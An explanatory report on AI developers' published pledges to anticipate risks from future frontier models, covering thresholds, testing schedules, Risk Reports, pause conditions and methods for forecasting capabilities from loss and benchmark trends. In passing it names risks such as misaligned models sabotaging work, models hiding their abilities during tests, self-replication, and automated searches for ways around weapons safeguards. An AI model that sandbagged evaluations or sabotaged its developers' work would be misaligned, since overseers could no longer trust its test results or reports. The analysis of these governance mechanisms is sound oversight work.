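# AI developers' pledges to anticipate the risks of more capable future systems, and how the pledges can be checked

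## What does a pledge to anticipate future risks consist of?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models have made public promises about dangers that later models might pose but present ones do not. A developer may promise, for instance, to study whether a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to have protections in place before it trains such a model. These pledges concern systems that nobody has built yet, unlike safety work on products already in use, such as blocking abusive requests. Most are voluntary. Some came out of agreements with governments, and the companies wrote the rest themselves.

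### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The term is relative, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. In an early agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies' promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, so they did not cover already released models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

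An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of how it tends to behave. The most important tests here look for dangerous capabilities, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw or troubleshooting the making of a pathogen. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model may fail if it lacks the ability, if its makers trained it to refuse, or if the testers prompted it poorly. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, a process called elicitation. Even so, Anthropic (2023) conceded in the first version of its safety policy that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

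A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a developer accepts that it needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says in its brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that developers mostly use such thresholds as a proxy for risk. Ability can at least be tested, whereas the harm a model does will depend on who uses it and against what defences, which no laboratory test can measure. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says the company had concluded that its model Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that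 level, and the company's own rules then called for stronger safeguards.

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer sets out its thresholds, its tests and the safeguards that go with them. These frameworks differ considerably in strictness. METR, a research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a model's release in nine, and conditions for halting its development in eight.

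### Why promise anything about a model that does not exist?

The most obvious reason to anticipate risks is that safeguards take time to build. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) said that security improvements, for example, need "adequate lead time", and proposed to forecast risks to gain that time. Anthropic thought its higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs as well as new procedures. A developer that starts work on safeguards only when a dangerous capability appears will have that capability without the matching protection, perhaps for months.

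A test after release may also come too late. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) observed that developers often discover what a model can do only after millions of people have used it and other firms have built it into their products. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for anyone to copy. An unreleased model can also cause harm if thieves steal its weights or staff misuse it internally. Developers therefore need to have safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities ready before or during training.

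A pledge can also change incentives inside the company. Karnofsky (2026) describes this purpose in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, looking back on work with METR in 2023 to develop the idea. If a company has declared it unsafe to train a model of a given ability without certain protections, its staff have a reason to develop those protections quickly. Karnofsky argues that the declaration need not be ironclad; it is enough that falling short would be embarrassing. That seems right, but a company has little to be embarrassed about if nobody outside can tell that it fell short.

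However, it is hard to write rules for systems that do not yet exist. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, but it pointed out that even the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while its own higher levels described systems that no one had made. It therefore promised to write its rules in stages. It would define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model, those for level 5 before it trained a level 4 model, and so on. Such a promise commits a company to having a rule, but not to any particular rule. Critics may fairly object that this lets the company choose whatever rule it likes later, though precise rules written in 2023 would probably have covered the wrong things.

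### From the White House to Seoul

The White House commitments of July 2023 were broad and set no capability thresholds or deadlines. Several companies agreed to red-team their new models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to elicit dangerous behaviour. The tests would cover biological and cyber risks and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also agreed to share information about emerging dangers, publish reports on significant new models and advance safety research. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

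In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the first from a major AI company. Anthropic credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The policy addressed catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It sorted models into numbered levels, and each level set conditions for storing, training and releasing a model. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. The next month, the UK government, preparing for an AI safety summit in November, published a guide to what such policies might contain and encouraged companies to publish theirs.

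OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. It named four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Staff would grade a model in each category from low to critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards. A dedicated team would send monthly reports to an advisory group, the company's leadership and the board. The advisory group could only make recommendations to the leadership, which would make the decisions, and the board could overrule the leadership.

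In May 2024, sixteen companies, including some outside the United States such as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, G42 and Zhipu.ai, accepted the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. They also agreed to be transparent with the public, except where disclosing details would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Later texts, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), have replaced the two company policies of 2023.

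### Five kinds of promise

These documents run together promises that bind a company in very different degrees.

The loosest kind of pledge is a promise to research a risk. In the White House text, the companies committed to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety", including research on how models reach their decisions and on making them harder to misuse. The text doesn't specify how much research a company must do or what questions it must answer, so a company with a single safety researcher could keep the promise.

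A developer that pledges to forecast commits to saying what it expects and when. Anthropic pledged in 2023 to produce internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood that the new model would reach the next safety level. It said the forecasts were "not hard commitments" and were only meant to inform people such as its executives and board. By contrast, if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach high risk, that alone obliged the company to harden its security by the time the model got there.

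Pledges to test at set points are more exact. Anthropic pledged to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI pledged to test after any increase of more than twofold. Anthropic also wanted a safety margin between the level that triggers action and the level it thought dangerous, and aimed to make that margin sixfold. Suppose a model reaches the warning level at effective compute *C* and becomes dangerous at 6*C*. A model that scores just under the warning level at one test will have reached almost 4*C* by the next, which is still below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5. If the interval were eightfold, the model could pass from below the warning level to beyond the dangerous one with no test in between. But this calculation assumes that the developer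 knows roughly how much effective compute would make a model dangerous, which is much of what the tests are supposed to find out. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

A pledge to prepare safeguards in advance is a promise about the state of the company rather than the model. Anthropic, for example, pledged that before it trained a level 3 model, its security would be strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense.

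The last kind is a promise to stop or delay. The Seoul signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic had already promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A promise to stop is empty without tests that show when the condition for stopping has been met. But a company could do all the research, forecasting and testing it promised and still release whatever it liked, if it had not also promised to stop.

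### Five questions for checking a pledge

Whether an outsider can check any of these promises depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. By when?
4. What record will remain?
5. What follows from failure?

"We will keep studying the risks of future systems" is an invented example of a familiar type of pledge. "We" could mean a department or a single employee, and "studying" could mean running controlled experiments or reading other people's papers. The pledge has no deadline and doesn't require anyone to write anything down. The company could break it only by ending all its research, so a report that the company kept it provides almost no information.

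A dated, testable version of the pledge would read: "By 30 June 2027 our head of safety will publish a forecast of the percentage chance that our next model will reach our biological-weapons threshold, along with the results of an outside laboratory's tests of our current model. We will not begin training the next model until both are public." This makes one officer responsible for the work and commits the developer to delaying training if either document is late. Anyone can check on 1 July whether the documents have been published. Once the new model has been tested, anyone can also compare the results with the forecast.

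Much still depends on how a company defines its threshold. The UK government advised companies to use specific observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold. It also doubted that any fixed list of tests could catch every risk, and recommended leaving room for expert judgement and surprises. These recommendations are in tension, because each allowance for judgement makes a breach easier to dispute.

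Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives the fullest proposal for the record a pledge should leave. Before a large training run, a company would state how much computation it expects to use, the dates, the nature of the data, how capable it expects the model to be, and who will test the model and for how long. Outsiders could later compare the plan with what happened. They could also check whether the computation, data and expected ability are in proportion, and ask questions if they are not. Companies may object that rivals would learn their costs and release dates. Belfield replies that companies can share the most sensitive details with governments alone, and that the paperwork is a small burden because a company planning such a run already has the information.

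A pledge to test by a specific date makes even small delays visible, which a pledge to test "regularly" would not. Anthropic (2026) keeps an admission from October 2024 on its policy's web page that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the promised three-month interval. It explained that it had used the extra days to improve elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This can be read as evidence that the rule worked, or that Anthropic relaxed it as soon as it became inconvenient.

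A precise pledge isn't necessarily an important one, however, because a company can easily be precise about something small. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists dated goals with their outcomes. One was to complete an internal report on data retention by 1 April 2026, and Anthropic completed it on 29 March. A more demanding goal was to build, by January 2027, an in-house method of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. The programme pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic assessed the result itself and declared the goal met in October 2026, after its automated system had equalled or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

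The fifth question covers both a model that fails a test and a company that breaks its pledge. The 2023 policies covered the first case in detail but the second only briefly. Anthropic's responsible officer would report shortcomings to the board each quarter, and OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results, but neither company named a penalty for itself. Both could also amend their policies, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they publicly explained why.

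The dated sentence above has the same weakness and a worse one. It requires the company to publish a forecast before training begins, but lets training go ahead whatever the result. The company could announce a 90 per cent chance that its next model will cross the biological-weapons threshold, start training the next morning, and still have kept its promise. To fix this, the sentence would also need to require that, if the forecast probability is above a stated level, training does not begin until the safeguards for that threshold are in place and someone outside the company has tested them.

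## What have the leading developers promised?

Anthropic built its first policy around a promise to pause, but its current policy consists mostly of promises to publish. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic had rewritten the whole policy in February, arguing that a developer that paused alone might hand the lead to less careful rivals. The change drew criticism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept more of the older design, in which a developer cannot release a model that crosses a threshold until the matching safeguards are ready.

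### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's policy centres on a table with two lists of safeguards: those the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it believes every frontier developer would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic would like outside bodies, and ultimately governments, to hold the whole industry to the second, higher standard, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

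The table lists four capability thresholds. Two concern weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of an expert whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. The third threshold covers misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, in positions where sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up, though Anthropic currently assesses this only for AI research.

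The two lists differ so much on new weapons that Anthropic could carry out its entire plan and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither their products nor the theft of their model weights would make an attack with such a weapon significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

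For known weapons and misaligned systems, Anthropic says it also expects to meet the industry standard, though it doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for new weapons. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, which a company could do even if the whole industry were unsafe.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without replacing them. A narrower point in the policy's favour is that readers can now see how much the two lists differ.

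Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for each safety level. Anthropic now asks for an argument instead, in effect a safety case, because it found fixed lists too rigid for models that nobody has built yet. It concedes that without fixed lists, companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. Anthropic has also dropped several of its 2023 promises. The current policy does not require it to forecast a model's abilities before each training run, and it sets no testing interval tied to effective compute. In March 2025, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

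### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Anthropic counts the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because AI is doing the research.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computation as the year before and gets three times as much out of each unit. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a single year, whereas doubling the yearly gain would only make it 18-fold. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g*² each year at the doubled rate.

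Anthropic compares the observed pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In July, the company specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress steady. That fits Anthropic's aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a laboratory could hand most of its research to AI, and lose much of its ability to follow that research, without meeting the threshold.

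The definition covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company used this provision on 10 November 2026, when it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

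A forward-looking pledge should allow a company to declare a threshold met before any model has crossed it, as Anthropic did. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, an outsider could not check the forecast a year later.

### The Roadmap

Anthropic keeps its dated safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments". As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed five:

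- By 15 December 2026, publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.
- By 1 January 2027, build a system that investigates misuse of its models with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.
- By 1 January 2027, move towards central records of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems.
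- By 15 January 2027, publish a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.
- By 1 July 2027, complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

The policy proposals are the easiest of these to check and require the least of the company. Anthropic can even meet the January policy goal by explaining why it has no proposal. The security goal matters much more to anyone worried about stolen weights, but outsiders have little way to tell whether a company has hardened its internal systems, and Anthropic withholds parts of the Roadmap to avoid helping attackers. The complete version is open to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

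The list has no dated goal for alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic retired its last dated alignment goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, and said it wanted to reflect on which goals work best. It still plans to publish any changes to Claude's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character, within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them.

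Anthropic may change any of its goals, though it says it will try not to relax one merely because it fell short. It keeps an archive of old goals so readers can see what changed. For example, Anthropic gave itself until 15 May 2026 to finish a first study of extreme security measures, then moved the date to 30 September, saying it wanted the same staff to work on more immediate improvements. Readers can verify the delay but not the reason for it.

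The November declaration left Anthropic with a smaller margin for putting safeguards in place than it had planned in its Roadmap. In October, the page still described dramatic automation of research as plausible "as soon as early 2027", by which time Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals. Central monitoring of AI development, one of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold, had a target date seven weeks after the company declared the threshold met. The safeguards may not be late, since the models in question may not exist yet, but the policy does not require Anthropic to slow down while the monitoring is unfinished.

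### Risk Reports and the 30-day rule

The policy's firmest deadlines are for Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models Anthropic has released to the public and any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must include other internal models only if it has concluded that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report.

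In the report, Anthropic must give the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk for each danger, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose missed Roadmap goals and any changes in safeguards since the previous report. If staff began using a significant new model between reports, Anthropic must discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable.

Three to six months is a long time at the present pace of development, so Anthropic added a rule for the gaps. Within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, however long staff have been using the model. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reached its conclusion on 1 May, it could publish on 31 May, three months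 after use began, and still meet the deadline. The rule would be much easier to check if the 30 days ran from the first internal use.

Every Risk Report must also have a part called "Looking forward", in which Anthropic has to describe its plans for monitoring and reducing risks but doesn't have to make predictions about its next model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the corresponding part on misalignment takes up about a page, after more than fifty pages on the models the company already had.

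Specialists at Anthropic draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. The board and the trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. This extra check seems sensible, because almost any company in a race can make that argument.

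Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. It is unclear whether Anthropic's November declaration that the threshold had been met is enough to make a review compulsory, because the declaration was based on future models and the requirement applies only when a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has sought reviews without being obliged to, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand one.

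### When Anthropic would wait

The conditional promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to models past the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic calls highly capable models.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

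These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic describes when it explains why it gave up its unconditional promise. For such a race, Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to delay, and states only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it would have that freedom without a policy. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

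Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was to last six weeks, but chief executive Dario Amodei said he was ready to extend it if "not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has a date, which the appendix lacks, but Anthropic still decides whether progress is satisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also describes a promise, made outside the policy, to give independent evaluators working inside the company access like that of employees. He still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

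Anthropic answers "who must act?" most clearly of the five checking questions, because it names the officers who decide. It has also strengthened the record by committing to pay an outside party, about once a year, to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. But GovAI noted that the Roadmap and the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy sets no penalty for a breach, and the board can amend it after consulting the trust, provided the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so anyone checking a promise must first find out which version contained it.

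### OpenAI

OpenAI relies more on checkpoints that a model has to pass. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each had two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI would not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI required safeguards during development as well. It promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

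OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement was far higher than Anthropic's threshold. One way for a model to reach it was to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A laboratory that had doubled its pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Its model might already have reached OpenAI's High level, however, which described a model as useful to every researcher as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant.

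The framework also covered dangers that OpenAI did not yet know how to measure well, which it called research categories. These included a model's ability to hide what it can do during tests and its ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI pledged to develop ways of assessing these dangers, but that is a very loose commitment.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judged whether the safeguards were adequate, but as in 2023, OpenAI's leadership decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Those leaders were also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI promised to publish its findings with major releases, which gives outsiders a record, but usually only after the decision has been made.

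OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic addresses the same problem in its appendix but, unlike OpenAI, does not start from a general duty to delay. Instead, it lists the cases in which it would have to. OpenAI's approach is easier to check because the company would have to announce that it was using the exception.

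OpenAI revised the framework in August 2026, shortly before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the 2025 promise to halt development should not be read as the rule that governed Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), published after OpenAI had paused training twice, the company added safety cases and a review at each step as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The review before staff use fills an important gap, because the 2025 framework focused on models that OpenAI planned to release.

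### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. By September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework set them for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and the automation of AI research, and took a more tentative approach to misalignment.

The company came closer than the others to building a forecast into its tests. It set an alert threshold below each critical level, at a point where a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. When a model triggered the alert, staff would work out how close it was to the critical level and prepare a response. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin, and its size is as hard to choose as that of Anthropic's margin was. A revision reported for April 2026 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are intended to give an even earlier warning.

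Google DeepMind promised that once a model reached a critical level, it would release the model only after a company governance body had accepted a safety case. In September 2025, it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Outsiders would not necessarily see the safety case. The company also said it "aimed" to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not dealt with. This promise is difficult to break because it states only an aim.

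Google DeepMind also tied its promises to other companies' behaviour early on. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might adopt the framework only if others did something similar. A year later, Anthropic made the same distinction between its own commitments and its recommendations for the industry, in more detail, and received much more attention for it.

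### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The 2025 policies of four other large developers were shorter, and they differed mainly in what would make the company stop. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta described catastrophic scenarios and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. This is a high bar, because a model that makes an attack easier may not count if other tools would also do. Microsoft, in its Frontier Governance Framework, used quick benchmark tests to pick out models that needed closer study, and promised to pause both development and deployment over any risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon promised only not to deploy a model past its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, and placed no limit on training.

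xAI was the most exact. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a public honesty test. Anyone with access to the model and the questions could check those numbers. But a model that lies in 49 per cent of such tests would pass, so the figure is precise without being reassuring.

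The table gives the date of each text because the companies revise them often.

| Developer and text | Forecast | Test | Publish | Stop or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy and October 2026 Roadmap | No forecast required for each model, but an expected doubling of AI progress can meet a threshold | Capabilities and alignment of every model in a Risk Report | Risk Reports every 3–6 months; analysis within 30 days of finding a much riskier internal model; dated goals and results | Delay highly capable models if clearly ahead, or if all close competitors can show strong safety |
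| OpenAI, April 2025 framework and November 2026 additions | Research on dangers it cannot yet measure well | Frontier models before release; review before staff use added in 2026 | Findings with major releases | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; halt development at Critical until it has defined them (2025 text) |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework and April 2026 revision | Alert thresholds that allow for progress before the next test; earlier tracked levels added in 2026 | Most powerful models, regularly | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | No release past a critical level until a governance body accepts the safety case |
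| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic scenarios, developed with outside experts | Whether the model uniquely enables a scenario | Model cards and research papers | No release at high risk; stop development at critical risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Benchmarks used as leading indicators | Closer study of models that score highly | Capabilities, limits and risk rating | Pause development and deployment over risks it cannot sufficiently reduce |
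| Amazon, February 2025 | Thresholds set in advance | Frontier models before deployment | Safety evaluation details at launch | No deployment past a threshold without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | Thresholds set in advance | Restricted questions and honesty | Intends to report on its compliance | No deployment if a system misses the numerical limits |

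## How can a developer forecast what its next models will be able to do?

A developer planning a new model knows roughly how much computation it will use, how much its training methods have improved, and how its earlier models scored on tests. To forecast the new model's abilities, the developer assumes that some past pattern in these figures will continue. Skill at predicting text improves quite regularly with computation, but the relationship between that skill and any particular ability is much less regular. To forecast harm, a developer must also guess what people will do with the model.

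### From computation to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token, and average the results. A token the model gave a 50 per cent chance adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 25 per cent adds about 1.39.

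Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as training grows. Researchers call the curve a scaling law, and often write it as

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the loss and *C* the computation. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The developer trains a series of small models, finds the values of *E*, *a* and *b* that fit them best, and reads off the loss of a model perhaps a thousand times larger. If *b* were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation would remove about 11 per cent of the remaining gap between *L* and *E*. The method is cheap, gives a number before the expensive run begins, and can be wrong in a way that everyone involved will notice.

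However, the curve describes one recipe, so a developer that changes its data or the design of its models has to fit a new curve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Reducing OpenAI's loss from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

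This doesn't show that a scaling law failed, because OpenAI plotted its losses against dates rather than computation. The company may have begun to use more computation or found a better training method. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that explanation. But anyone who had extended the line by date in January 2026 would have greatly underestimated the pace of improvement.

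Comparing companies is harder still, because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one cuts the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second looks much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its losses look lower. An outsider can reasonably compare how fast each company's loss is falling, but not the losses themselves.

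### From loss to skills

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses fall to about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50 per cent. Nobody has a formula for calculating from that increase whether a model will be able to find software flaws or plan an experiment. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

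The link is also weak because pretraining is only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, which follows it, a model practises tasks and developers reward success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But loss leaves out all later gains, which can be very large.

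*Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, tabulates Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a safety team that watched only loss would have seen almost no progress.

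Kaplan also warns that a company can shift its loss by changing its training mix or the format of the test. This problem, minor while loss is a research tool, would become serious if a forecast of loss decided whether the company had to stop. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that a limit on pretraining would also give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

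### From old scores to new ones

A developer can also forecast test scores without using loss, by extending the trend in scores from its own smaller models or from all developers' past models. These scores at least concern the skill in question. The most common mistake is to misjudge the shape of the curve. A score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent, so steady progress tends to look slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

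Suppose a model scores 2 per cent on a test, and the odds that it solves a problem double every six months. It will score about 4 per cent after six months, 8 per cent after a year, 14 per cent after 18 months and 25 per cent after two years. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect only about 10 per cent after two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

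It is often unclear which curve to use. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the AI research institute Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and one that steepens without limit, and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Testing curves this way guards against choosing one that matches the past only because it is flexible, but it can't reveal a training method that nobody has used yet.

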